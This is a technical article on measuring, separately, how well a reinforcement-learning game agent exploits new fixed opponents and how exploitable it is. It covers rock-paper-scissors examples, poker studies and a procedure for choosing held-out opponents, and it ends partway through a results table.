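# Measuring adaptation and safety separately when testing a learned game-playing agent against new opponents

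## What adaptation and safety mean in a contest between two agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error: the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour actions that brought more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way for board games, poker, video games and simulated robot contests, where the reward also depends on what a second player does. An agent often meets different opponents after training than it practised against, so anyone judging it wants to know both whether it can take advantage of a new opponent and whether that opponent can take advantage of it.

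Adaptation is how much an agent improves its score by adjusting its play to a particular fixed opponent. Safety here refers only to a limit on how much the agent can lose to an opponent that tries to beat it, not to whether the agent is harmless to people. For example, a poker program is safe to within one chip a hand if no opponent can beat it by more than that.

Testing adaptation and testing safety require different opponents. A fixed opponent follows the same rule for choosing its moves throughout the test, though it may randomise and react to what happens within a game. A learning adversary keeps training to beat the agent during the test.

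### Game value, best response and exploitability

A policy, or strategy, is the rule a player uses to assign a probability to each available action, given what the player has observed so far. Strictly speaking, an agent that adjusts over a long match follows one large policy, since its adjustments are reactions to what it has observed. It is usually easier to use "policy" for the rule the agent would use in the next round or hand, and to treat adaptation as a change from one such policy to another.

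The definitions are simplest in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins whatever the other loses. In every finite game of this kind, each player has a game value, which is the highest average payoff that player can guarantee against any opponent. In games generally, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. In the two-player zero-sum case, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees a player their game value. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that this is equivalent to doing as well as possible against the worst-case opponent. A best response is a strategy that scores highest against a given strategy.

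Exploitability puts a number on the lack of safety. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define it in the standard way. If u₂(π, σ) is the opponent's average winnings when the agent plays π and the opponent plays σ, and v₂ is the opponent's game value, then

exploitability(π) = [the largest u₂(π, σ) over all σ] − v₂

This is the amount a best-responding opponent wins beyond its own game value. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium strategy. Subtracting v₂ leaves only the loss due to the policy, because in some games the player in the worse seat loses on average even with perfect play.

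A related quantity, NashConv, is the sum of both seats' exploitabilities. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) halve the NashConv that the software library OpenSpiel reports to get a figure per player. A reader who doesn't know which convention a published figure uses may misread it by a factor of two.

Alongside exploitability, Li and Huang define the maximum gain over safe play against a particular fixed opponent. It equals the most that any strategy could win against that opponent, minus the agent's game value. This maximum depends on the agent's best response to the opponent, while exploitability depends on the opponent's best response to the agent.

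### A worked example

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game value is 0 for both players, and the only Nash equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3. Suppose the agent meets a fixed opponent that plays Rock 50% of the time, Paper 25% and Scissors 25%. A lean towards Rock is realistic, since 35% of human players open with it, according to the forum essay *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*.

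Against this opponent, Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 a round. Rock wins a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0. Scissors wins a quarter and loses half, for an average of −0.25. Uniform play earns the mean of these three averages, which is 0. The best response is therefore to always play Paper, and no strategy can average more than 0.25 a round against this opponent.

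An opponent facing uniform play cannot do better than 0, so uniform play has exploitability 0. If an agent always plays Paper, an opponent can play Scissors and win every round, so always playing Paper has exploitability 1, the worst possible in this game.

The agent can also compromise between the two by playing Paper with probability q and choosing uniformly the rest of the time. It earns 0.25 in the Paper rounds and nothing in the others, so its gain is 0.25q. Its worst opponent always plays Scissors, which wins the Paper rounds and breaks even in the rest, so its exploitability is q. Each extra point of gain therefore adds four points of exploitability.

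| Agent's policy | Average score against the Rock-leaning opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Paper half the time, otherwise uniform (q = 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Always Paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always Rock | 0 | 1 |
| Always Scissors | −0.25 | 1 |
| Rock one third, Paper two thirds | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The structure of the game puts gain and safety in tension. To exploit the opponent's bias towards Rock, the agent must play Paper more often than Scissors, and another opponent can exploit any such imbalance. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) describe the same effect in trained agents as overfitting to one opponent's behaviour.

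Adaptation and safety usually conflict, but not always. Some games have several Nash equilibrium strategies, and an agent may be able to pick the one that earns the most against its current opponent without becoming more exploitable. Rock-paper-scissors has only one, so any strategy that earns more than it against a particular opponent is also more exploitable.

However, neither number can substitute for the other. Three policies in the table have exploitability 1, but they score 0.25, 0 and −0.25 against the same opponent. Two policies score 0, but one is perfectly safe and the other is as unsafe as possible. Mixing Rock and Paper, as in the last row, gives an exploitability of one third and a gain of one sixth. The simple compromise with q set to one third has the same exploitability but gains only one twelfth. How much safety an agent gives up for a given gain depends on how it deviates,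 so no formula can convert one into the other without that knowledge.

Exploitability depends only on the agent's policy, while gain depends on the opponent's as well. If the opponent instead played Scissors half the time and Rock and Paper a quarter of the time each, always playing Paper would lose an average of 0.25 a round, but its exploitability would still be 1.

Always playing Paper can still be a good choice, because exploitability measures the worst case, which may not occur. Suppose the agent faces the Rock-leaning opponent with probability 1 − x and a dedicated Scissors player with probability x. Always playing Paper then earns 0.25(1 − x) − x on average, which is positive as long as x is below one in five. A tester who knew x could calculate whether the strategy was worthwhile. Nobody knows x for a new opponent, so it makes sense to measure both the gain and the exposure and let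 whoever will use the agent weigh them.

A perfectly safe player can still place poorly in a tournament. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, replayed round-robin tournaments among 25 entrants from a rock-paper-scissors programming competition, 24 of which tried to model their opponents and one of which chose at random. The random player was perfectly safe, since nobody can beat it on average, but it came 20th. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, observe that the winners of the human world championships are never equilibrium players.

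The same game shows that a test against a fixed opponent can miss weaknesses. Fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to those frequencies. Against the Rock-leaning opponent it soon settles on Paper and earns 0.25 a round, so a test with that opponent would reveal no weakness. But its next move is determined by the history. As McCracken and Bowling point out, an opponent that knows the rule can predict that move and play the one that beats it.

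### An early separation of the demands

By the mid-2000s, researchers on learning in games had begun to state these demands separately. In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham complained that most work in the field did not start with a precise statement of what a learning algorithm was for. They credited Bowling and Veloso with the earliest formal requirements in artificial intelligence, which were that a learner settle on a fixed policy and that this policy be a best response whenever the other players also settle. Powers and Shoham objected that such requirements constrain how the agent plays but barely address the rewards it receives. The requirements also hold only in the limit, so they guarantee nothing over any finite stretch of play.

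Their replacement makes three demands on average payoff in a repeated game. For any small margin ε and failure probability δ there must be a number of rounds, growing no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the game, after which the following hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent from a chosen target class, the average payoff is within ε of the best response to that opponent.
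- Safety: against any opponent whatever, the average payoff is no more than ε below the security value, which is the most the player can guarantee. In a zero-sum game this is the game value.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the agent does about as well as it would in a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone.

The target class is a parameter because no learner can do well against every opponent. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006), which presents a later version of the criteria, illustrates this with two opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. One cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects for ever. The other cooperates until the agent first cooperates, then defects for ever. Whichever move the agent opens with, one of these opponents would then defect for ever,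 and the agent has to choose before it can learn which one it is facing. The criteria therefore require a best response only against the target class, and the later version requires only the best response still attainable after an initial period of exploration. Against opponents outside the class, the agent must earn at least its security value.

The algorithm that Powers and Shoham built to meet the criteria has visibly separate parts. It opens with a strategy designed to earn a high payoff if the opponent adjusts to it, and checks whether the opponent's move frequencies remain stable. If they do, it plays a best response to them. Otherwise, it keeps the opening strategy if that has been earning a good payoff, and responds to the opponent's recent moves if not. Throughout the rest of the game, it monitors its average payoff and switches to the security strategy if the average falls too low.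 Powers and Shoham proved that the algorithm meets the criteria when the target class is stationary opponents, which draw every move from one unchanging distribution.

In zero-sum games, compatibility needs no separate guarantee. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game yields the game value, so two copies of an agent that each stay within ε of that value already satisfy the compatibility demand. The remaining demands are a guarantee against particular opponents and a guarantee against all opponents, which roughly correspond to adaptation and safety.

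Safety in the criteria differs from low exploitability because it concerns an average over a long match, while exploitability concerns a single policy. An agent could play always-Paper at the start, lose twenty rounds to a Scissors player, then switch to uniform play for good. Its average payoff would climb back towards zero as the match went on, so it would meet the long-run criterion even though it had the highest possible exploitability for those twenty rounds. Anyone testing an agent that is still adjusting has to decide which of these they mean by safety.

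In *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, Chakraborty and Stone (2010) later widened the target class to opponents that react to a bounded number of recent moves, and promised the security strategy's protection against nearly all others. Their guarantee also has one exception, an opponent that knows the algorithm's decision function exactly and can plan to fool it, and a learning adversary with enough training time comes close to this.

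Outside zero-sum games, an agent can receive its security value, the most it can guarantee itself, and still be exploited. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, use a version of Chicken in which both players get 0.5 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. Against an opponent that commits to never yielding, an adaptive agent's best reply is to yield and get 0.25. This equals its security value, so the agent counts as safe even though the bully gets four times as much. DiGiovanni and Tewari therefore also require that opponents have no incentive to bully the agent. This problem does not arise in a zero-sum game, because minimizing one's own loss also minimizes the opponent's winnings.

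### Why average return settles neither question

The usual score in reinforcement learning is average return, the mean reward over the games an agent has played. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) contrast this with the usual practice in game theory of measuring how an agent performs against a nemesis, its worst-case opponent. They argue that neither measure is generally enough alone.

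Average return cannot isolate adaptation because it contains no comparison with the unadjusted agent. An agent that always plays Paper scores 0.25 against a field of opponents that lean towards Rock. An agent that starts with uniform play earns the same score once it has learned the lean. If half the field leans towards Scissors instead, the first agent's average drops to 0, while the second learns to play Rock against those opponents and still approaches 0.25. The average against the original field did not reveal this difference because every opponent in it leaned towards Rock.

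An agent's average return against the opponents it has met is a poor measure of safety because it gives little information about how much the most damaging opponent would win. Lanctot and colleagues ran 43 programs from two old competitions against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds, and recorded each program's average return and the most that any of the 43 won from it. Two of the strongest programs, Iocainebot and Phasenbott, averaged 255 and 232 points a match, which looks like a modest difference in skill. But the most any program won from Iocainebot was 5 points, compared with about 112 from Phasenbott. These are only lower estimates of exploitability, since none of the programs had trained specifically to beat either of them.

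Head-to-head results against a strong player can mislead in the same way. Timbers and colleagues used A2C, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent on Leduc poker, a game small enough for a computer to work out exact best responses. The agent lost 0.72 a game against a policy from a solver that approximates equilibrium. Best responses to the agent would have won 4.78 summed over the two seats, or 2.39 per seat, which is more than three times as much. The summed figure for an agent choosing its moves at random was 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly more exploitable. An opponent playing near equilibrium gains from some of the agent's mistakes as they occur, but it does not adjust its play to exploit them.

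Some recent work reports the two results side by side. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026), again on Leduc poker, reports a gain of 0.0718 against a pool of weak opponents and a change of −0.0126 against the worst opponent. Shen and How did much the same for agents that control simulated robots, testing them against one trained opponent that stayed fixed and another that kept training against the agent as it adapted.

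## Choosing opponents the agent has not seen

Both tests start with choosing the opponents. Measuring adaptation requires held-out opponents, meaning ones that played no part in the agent's training or in any tuning decision, because an agent that does well against an opponent it practised on may only have memorised a good reply to it.

The term "unseen" covers a wide range of opponents. A tester could generate new opponents by changing a random seed or borrow them from a rival team, and in either case could truthfully say that the agent had never met them.

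### Degrees of novelty

The mildest kind of unseen opponent is a new random variant of a familiar style. Caen and colleagues made their training and test opponents by distorting an equilibrium poker strategy in the same way with different random seeds. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) tested a poker agent partly on softened versions of its practice opponents, such as a "maniac" that raises 75% of the time instead of 95%. A good score against variants shows that the agent has not just memorised individual opponents, but it gives little information about how the agent would do against opponents that make different kinds of mistakes.

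An opponent has a new style if it has a weakness that no training opponent had. Such opponents can be hard to find because two opponents can behave differently and still share a weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, Paper is the best response both to a player that always chooses Rock and to one that chooses Rock half the time, so an agent that has learned to beat one can already beat the other.

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) address the same problem in cooperative games, where the agent must work with an unfamiliar partner. They choose test partners by how much the best responses to them differ. For each candidate partner i, they train a best response and record how often various events, such as picking up a dish, occur in its play as a vector θᵢ. For any set of candidates, they build a matrix K with entries Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, and look for the set whose matrix has the largest determinant.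 The determinant is zero if two of the vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as they spread apart.

In rock-paper-scissors, the vector could hold the frequencies of Rock, Paper and Scissors. Two opponents that lean towards Rock both have the best response (0, 1, 0), so every entry of K is 1 and the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. If one of them leans towards Scissors instead, its best response is (1, 0, 0), and the determinant rises to 1. The method depends on a sensible list of events, which the tester must write by hand. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses this method to select 12 held-out partners for each game layout.

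A good result against new styles shows that the agent can find and exploit a weakness it never met in training. But if the same person invented the training and test styles, both sets may leave out the same kinds of play.

Opponents built by other people or methods reduce that risk. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which describes a competition for language-model agents in strategic and social games, keeps some of the top teams' entries as a fixed reference set for testing later agents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports testing a frozen agent against whoever was playing on the public ladder of an online strategy game. Success against such opponents shows that the agent does not rely on its designer's assumptions about opponents.

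Testing an agent against a population of unseen opponents still doesn't show how it would do against an opponent built to beat it. Lanctot and colleagues measured the difference for their 43 rock-paper-scissors bots. For each bot, they compared the most that any bot in the population won from it with the most that any of eight learning programs won after training against it. On average, the population's best result was only 75% of the learning programs' best.

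The last kind of unseen opponent is an exploiter, which the agent cannot have seen because it is trained against the finished agent. An exploiter belongs in the safety test. It is a poor test of adaptation because its training favours play that gives this agent little to exploit. If the exploiter wins little, then one training method with one computing budget failed to find a large weakness, though a better method might still find one.

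A tester can use several of these kinds of opponent together but should report the results for each kind separately. An average over many mild variants and a few outsiders could hide a failure against the outsiders.

### A held-out test in rock-paper-scissors

Lanctot and colleagues measured how much an agent's score falls when its opponents are new. They trained an agent against 33 of the 43 bots using IMPALA, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then tested it only on the other 10. They repeated this with 50 different choices of the 10 test bots. The agent averaged about 120 to 130 points per episode of 1,000 rounds against bots it had not trained on. When they trained and tested the agent on the same bots, it scored about 220.

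Uniform play averages 0 against every bot, so the agent won a substantial amount from opponents it had not seen, but only a little over half of what it could win from familiar ones.

Repeating the split matters because one bot can dominate the average score over a set of ten. One of the 43 bots always plays Rock, and an agent that notices this can win nearly all 1,000 rounds, which alone adds almost 100 points to the average. So the agent's result on a single split could look excellent or poor depending on whether the ten included this bot.

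A related experiment suggests why the score fell. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the bots' next moves, using games among 30 of them. It was right 69.1% of the time in games among those 30 and 55.7% in games among the bots left out. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. When only the other player was new, accuracy fell only to 67.4%, but when only the bot being predicted was new, it fell to 57.8%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in working out the new bot's own rule.

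The drop from 220 to 120–130 is not purely an effect of novelty, because the agent in the held-out test also had ten fewer bots to learn from. A cleaner test would compare that agent's score on the left-out bots with its score on its 33 training bots.

### When the choice of opponents changes the ranking

Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, used five recipes to train agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens. In most of them, the agent practised more and more against saved copies of itself. A-plus differed from the baseline recipe, A, only in that the training program had to choose the next opponent from a fixed list of other players 40% of the time. Ananda Kumar then tested the 20 strongest agents against each other in a playoff and against four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based bot and two large language models.

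All four outside opponents did worst against agents from the A-plus recipe. The language models won 7.3% of their games against these agents, compared with 11.6% to 14.8% against agents from the other recipes. Yet the three A-plus agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th of the 20 in the playoff. The playoff champion came from another recipe and beat all 19 rivals, but it ranked only fourth against the language models. A developer who looked only at the playoff would have rejected the recipe that did best against the outside opponents.

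This is limited evidence about play against unseen opponents. The random player and the rule-based bot were both on A-plus's practice list, so only the language models were held out. All four opponents were also weak. One language model won half its games against the random player, and the other won 66%. The experiment therefore can't distinguish skill against unseen opponents from skill against weak ones, and results against a strong unseen opponent might have ranked the recipes much as the playoff did. Ananda Kumar suggests that practice against varied opponents prepares an agent for unfamiliar play, but did not test this explanation. The three A-plus agents are also snapshots of a single training run. The agents kept no record of an opponent's earlier games, so the results concern strength against different opponents rather than adaptation from game to game.

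*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between results against familiar and unfamiliar opponents. It compares systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the code that controls a team in a three-a-side capture-the-flag game. The paper's own system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the opponents that later candidates must face, while a rival system, ShinkaEvolve, does not. Each finished team played 20 games against each of ten opponents, only five of which had served as opponents during development.

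ShinkaEvolve's teams won 78.0% of their games against the seen opponents but only 34.2% against the unseen ones, a drop of almost 44 points. FAMOU's teams won 74.3% and 61.7%, a drop of under 13 points. ShinkaEvolve therefore led against the seen opponents, and FAMOU led against the unseen ones. ShinkaEvolve's lead was small, though, given that FAMOU's win rate against the seen opponents had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs. When a different language model did the rewriting, FAMOU led on both sets. The safest reading is that the first comparison shows no clear difference between the systems against seen opponents, but a 27-point lead for FAMOU against unseen ones.

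A gap like this could also arise if the unseen opponents were harder. That seems unlikely here, since the researchers' rough strength ratings were, if anything, lower for the unseen opponents. The two sets were partly related. For example, both included teams that assign roles by a kind of auction, so the unseen set falls somewhere between new variants and new styles. FAMOU also used more computing power, because the researchers matched the systems only on the number of rewriting steps.

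Rankings can depend just as heavily on the choice of partners in cooperative games. Wang and colleagues compared five training algorithms in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. On one layout, the algorithm that ranked fourth with human partners ranked first with partners trained by self-play (practice with copies of themselves). With partners chosen for their diverse best responses, the ranking matched the human-partner ranking exactly on that layout and differed on another only in the order of two algorithms. These results are encouraging, but they are limited evidence because they cover only five algorithms on two layouts.

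### How a set of opponents goes wrong

An agent's scores against training and test opponents will be close if it generalises well, but also if the test opponents closely resemble the training opponents, so the tester has to examine the opponents themselves. In the rock-paper-scissors population, a few programmers submitted two entries each, and the strongest bot, Greenberg, is an extension of Iocainebot. Two others, Piedra and SweetRock, both predict moves from counts of past actions, and they average 146.08 and 146.25 points against the population. If a tester picks 33 of the 43 bots at random for training, the bot most similar to a given left-out bot has a 79% chance (33/42) of being in the training set. The 120 to 130 points may therefore overstate what the agent would win against unrelated bots.

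In *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adjust to new partners in Overcooked, the researchers paired the best responses to the training partners with the test partners, and vice versa. The best responses scored highly only with the partners they were meant for, so knowing how to play with a training partner was little help with a test partner. The researchers also compared the partners' choices in 10,000 game situations using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions. It averaged 0.331 between training and test partners, and 0.298 between a random player and the test partners. An average can hide one nearly identical pair, so a tester should also look at the closest pair.

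A designer who tries many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best test score has tuned on the test opponents, even if the agent never trained against them. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. On average, the highest measured win rate will be nearly 4 points above the true one. This overestimate shows up as a drop in score when the chosen version plays a fresh set of opponents.

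Caen and colleagues avoided tuning on their test opponents by using opponents set aside from the training population. Li and colleagues ran their unseen opponents every 40 steps during development. This is harmless as long as nobody acts on the results, and they reported the final step rather than the best one. Lanctot and colleagues appear to have chosen their learning settings using all 43 bots before splitting them, which is a mild form of tuning on the test opponents.

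When every opponent is weak, all agents score highly and their scores differ little. All 20 of Ananda Kumar's finalists won between 86% and 94% of their games against the random player. To cover a range of skill, Wang and colleagues add earlier snapshots of each chosen partner, taken when it achieved about half its final score. They found that the algorithms fell further short of the best possible score with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones.

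Testing against too few strong opponents can also leave an agent's limits unclear. On the Generals.io ladder, a fit to all 1,069 games against humans gave 132 as the opponent rating at which the agent would win half its games, with a 95% interval of 120 to 151. A fit to only the 488 games against opponents rated 90 or above gave 123, with an interval of 108 to 217.

If a test includes only stationary opponents, whose move frequencies never change, an agent can succeed by averaging everything it has observed, and the test will not measure how slowly the agent notices a change. Many of the rock-paper-scissors bots have fixed strategies but are not stationary, because they react to past moves.

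Fictitious play, which responds to the frequencies of all past moves, shows how much this can lower an agent's score. Suppose the Rock-leaning opponent from the earlier example switches its lean to Scissors after 500 rounds. At the switch, the average counts are 250 Rock, 125 Paper and 125 Scissors. After n more rounds, Paper's total score against the recorded moves is 125 − n/4 and Rock's is n/4, so fictitious play keeps choosing Paper until n reaches 250. It loses 0.25 points a round on average during that time, losing about half of the 125 points it had won.

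With a scripted switch, this appears as a dip in the score. *CooT* reports such a test, in which the agent took one to six episodes to recover its full score after its partner changed. Murgoci and colleagues included one opponent that alternates between two styles every 50 hands, but they acknowledge having no separate measure for opponents that change.

### Splitting and documenting the set

The following procedure guards against these failures:

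1. Write down which opponents the agent is supposed to handle, and which degrees of novelty the test will cover. Do this before looking at any results.
2. Record where each candidate came from, including its author, training method, random seed and any code it borrows. Put relatives in one group, such as two entries by the same programmer or snapshots of the same training run.
3. Assign whole groups to training, tuning or testing. If there are too few groups for a separate test set, rotate which ones are left out and repeat many times, as in the rock-paper-scissors experiment.
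4. Play the best responses to the training opponents against the test opponents. If one of them earns nearly as much as the test opponent's own best response, relabel that opponent as a variant or move it to the training set.
5. Check that the test set requires different best responses, covers a range of strength and includes at least one opponent that changes style. Remove opponents that lose by malfunctioning. The reference teams in *MINDGAMES* for the social deduction game Secret Mafia forfeited at most 9% of their games, compared with 33% for some lower-ranked entries.
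6. Seal the test set until the agent and all its settings are final, and log every use of it. A set that someone else maintains makes this easier. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), for instance, uses the held-out players supplied with Melting Pot 2.0, a public test suite.
7. Repeat any ranking of agents with a second draw of opponents. In *CooT*, the adaptive agent scored 38.3 on the selected partners, just behind a rival on 41.1, but led the same rival by 47.3 to 36.1 on one of two random sets. The spreads between training runs were wide enough that neither lead was secure.
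8. Publish a list of the opponents with their origin, degree of novelty, strength and number of games, and balance the schedule across seats and roles. The Generals.io study lists every opponent that played at least ten games, marks which were human, and merges the accounts that its two top players confirmed as their own. It also states that nobody arranged games in advance and that earlier versions of the agent had played on one of the accounts, which matters because regular players may already have met them.

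## Measuring how much the agent gains against a fixed opponent

A tester can let the agent play each held-out opponent for a while and record its score. That score alone cannot isolate adaptation, so the tester also needs to know what the agent would have scored against the same opponent without adjusting, and the most that any strategy could have scored.

### Running the test

The basic procedure has five steps:

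1. Freeze the opponent. It must start every match in the same state, and nobody may retrain it during the test.
2. Fix the length of a match in advance.
3. Clear whatever the agent remembers, play a full match and record the score in every round. Repeat this many times and average the curves.
4. Play the same number of matches with the agent's adaptation switched off.
5. Work out the best response to the opponent and what it scores on average.

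A result can depend on the length of the match, so it holds only for the match length at which it was measured. Li and Huang tested a cautious method in Leduc poker that waits for strong evidence before it departs from equilibrium play. At the main match length, the method had not begun to exploit any of the twelve opponents that made small mistakes spread over many situations. In a larger version of the game, their own method found weaknesses in more opponents when the matches were longer.

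While it waited, the cautious method kept losing potential gains by probing, which means making moves to learn about its opponent rather than to win. The score should include these losses. Li and Huang include them by calculating the expected gain of the strategy the agent used in each hand.

Their calculation also removes luck, but it requires a small game and full access to both players' strategies. In other cases, the tester has to average over many matches. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, a player who always chooses Paper against the Rock-leaning opponent averages 0.25 a round, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Estimating that average to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,050 rounds. Each match supplies only one round for each point on the curve, so estimating a single point takes about 1,050 matches. Averaging over blocks of 50 rounds cuts this to about 21 matches,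 but hides any change within a block.

### From a curve to a number

For one opponent, let A be the agent's average score, B the average score of the same agent without adaptation, and M the average score of the best response. Then

gain = A − B

share of available gain captured = (A − B) / (M − B)

The share is 0 if adjusting made no difference and 1 if the agent did as well as the best response. It is negative if adjusting made the agent worse. In a large game, the tester may have to train an approximate best response instead of calculating an exact one. That usually makes M too low and the share too high.

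The result also depends on which part of the curve the tester uses. Suppose two agents each play 500 rounds against the Rock-leaning opponent, and both would play uniformly without adaptation, so B is 0 and M is 0.25. One, the late switcher, plays uniformly for 100 rounds while it counts the opponent's moves, then always plays Paper. The other, the early hedger, detects the lean almost immediately but plays Paper only half the time and uniformly otherwise.

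| Measure | Late switcher | Early hedger |
|---|---|---|
| Final score per round | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Share captured at the end | 100% | 50% |
| Total over 500 rounds | 100 | 62.5 |
| Share captured over 500 rounds | 80% | 50% |
| Total over the first 100 rounds | 0 | 12.5 |
| Rounds before it captures 40% of the available gain | 100 | almost none |
| Rounds before it captures 90% of the available gain | 100 | never |

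The final score shows what the agent eventually learned. The total, or area under the curve, also counts what it gave up while learning. In a match of 200 rounds the two agents would tie on 25 points, and in any shorter match the hedger would win. Time to adapt depends on the threshold, so the tester should choose it before seeing any curves.

Some researchers plot a running average of all rounds so far, which makes adaptation look slower than it is. At round 200, the late switcher has been earning 0.25 a round for the last 100 rounds, but its running average is only 0.125.

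### Separating adaptation from general strength

The hardest part of the procedure is finding a fair value for B. Murgoci and colleagues built a poker agent that makes this easier. One part of its neural network reads the current hand, and another reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In the test, they masked that record, so the same trained agent had to play each hand as if it were the first.

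The table gives their Leduc poker results in big blinds (the standard unit of stake) per hand. The last column is the average of the best-response scores they list for each opponent.

| Opponents | With history | History masked | Equilibrium strategy | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 familiar | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| 12 new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |

Masking the history cut the agent's winnings by about half against both groups. It won the remaining half without information about the opponent's earlier play, so a tester who saw only the 1.10 and the 1.16 would have credited adaptation with about twice its real contribution.

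Murgoci and colleagues caution that the agent was not trained to play well without its history, so the masked agent may be worse than one designed to play without it. The gap would then overstate the benefit of adapting. They respond that the masked agent earned more than an equilibrium strategy against both groups, and about as much as, or less than, a separate agent with no history reader. They conclude that the gap is a lower bound on the benefit.

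Their evidence does not establish a lower bound. In their results, the equilibrium strategy earned slightly more than the masked agent against the new opponents. If the masked agent is worse than one trained without a history reader, masking removed some ordinary skill along with the adaptation, which would make the gap too large. It is safer to treat the gap as an estimate and check it against a separately trained agent without memory. Murgoci and colleagues trained two such agents. The one that practised only against copies of itself earned about 0.5 against the familiar Leduc opponents, close to the masked score. The other is a fairer comparison because it practised against the same kinds of opponents as the full agent, and the full agent outscored it too.

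An equilibrium strategy is a less suitable baseline because the difference in scores then includes anything the agent does better or worse than equilibrium play regardless of its opponent. The game value, which Li and Huang use, is even less suitable because an equilibrium strategy often wins more than the game value from a weak opponent without adjusting. In Leduc poker, the game value averaged over the two seats is zero, but the equilibrium strategy won 0.41 from the familiar opponents.

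### Dividing by the gain that was available

Murgoci and colleagues also tested their agent in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single round of betting. They divided its score against each new opponent by the best-response score, and the average fraction rose steadily during training. The average raw score barely rose, which by itself would have suggested that the agent was not learning to exploit new opponents.

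The two averages give different results because far more can be won from some opponents than from others. The best response earns 0.439 a hand from one of the new Kuhn opponents and only 0.066 from another. An extra 0.03 a hand is 7% of what is available from the first and 45% from the second. Either improvement adds only 0.004 to the plain average over seven opponents.

The same adjustment makes the agent's relative drop in score from familiar to new opponents smaller in Kuhn poker. The agent earned 0.38 against the familiar group and 0.10 against the new one, a fall of almost three quarters. But the best-response scores average 0.41 for the familiar group and 0.20 for the new one. As a percentage of the best-response score, the agent's score fell from 94% to 49%, or by about half.

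In Leduc poker, the adjustment works in the other direction. The agent still adapted to opponents it had never met, but less fully than the raw scores suggest. It earned slightly more from the new opponents than from the familiar ones, and Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it exploits both equally well. However, the new opponents were easier to exploit. With the masked agent as the baseline, the agent captured about 57% of the available gain from the familiar group and 46% from the new group.

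When the raw score is divided by the best-response score, as Murgoci and colleagues do, an agent can get a high fraction without adapting. One of their Kuhn opponents always bets with a queen. An equilibrium strategy earns 0.166 a hand against it and the best response earns 0.217, so an agent that plays the equilibrium strategy and never adapts scores 76%. Subtracting the baseline from both numbers, as in the formula above, fixes this.

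The fraction is also unreliable when its denominator, the best response's gain, is small. If the best response earns only 0.066, an error of 0.01 in the agent's score moves the fraction by 15 percentage points. Murgoci and colleagues left one near-equilibrium opponent out of their averages because its best-response score was about 0.001. A more reliable summary is the total gain over all opponents divided by the total available gain, reported alongside the result for each opponent.

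### Reporting each opponent separately

Caen and colleagues report that their Leduc agent, StratFormer, won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than an equilibrium strategy did against the same 12 held-out opponents. The opponents represented six styles of play, each in a moderate and a strong version.

The agent and the baseline received identical cards, because luck in the deal can easily hide a difference of a tenth of a big blind. Suppose a single hand's result has a standard deviation of 2 big blinds. If two players each play 3,000 hands on separate deals, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.052 big blinds. If they play the same deals and their results have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.023 big blinds. On separate deals, they would need five times as many hands to match that.

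The table below lists the gain against each opponent. The second column is the opponent's exploitability, and the last column is the gain divided by that exploitability. This ratio is approximate because the baseline's score was not exactly the game value.

| Opponent | Available gain | StratFormer's gain | Published 95% interval | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, moderate | 0.15 | −0.058 | ±0.050 | −39% |
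| Over-caller, moderate | 0.23 | −0.171 | ±0.025 | −74% |
| Loose aggressive, moderate | 0.25 | −0.020 | ±0.050 | −8% |
| Tight passive, moderate | 0.33 | 0.071 | ±0.026 | 22% |
| Passive, strong | 0.33 | 0.139 | ±0.011 | 42% |
| Nit (folds too often), moderate | 0.34 | −0.021 | ±0.025 | −6% |
| Maniac (raises too often), moderate | 0.46 | 0.173 | ±0.031 | 38% |
| Nit, strong | 0.48 | 0.084 | ±0.045 | 18% |
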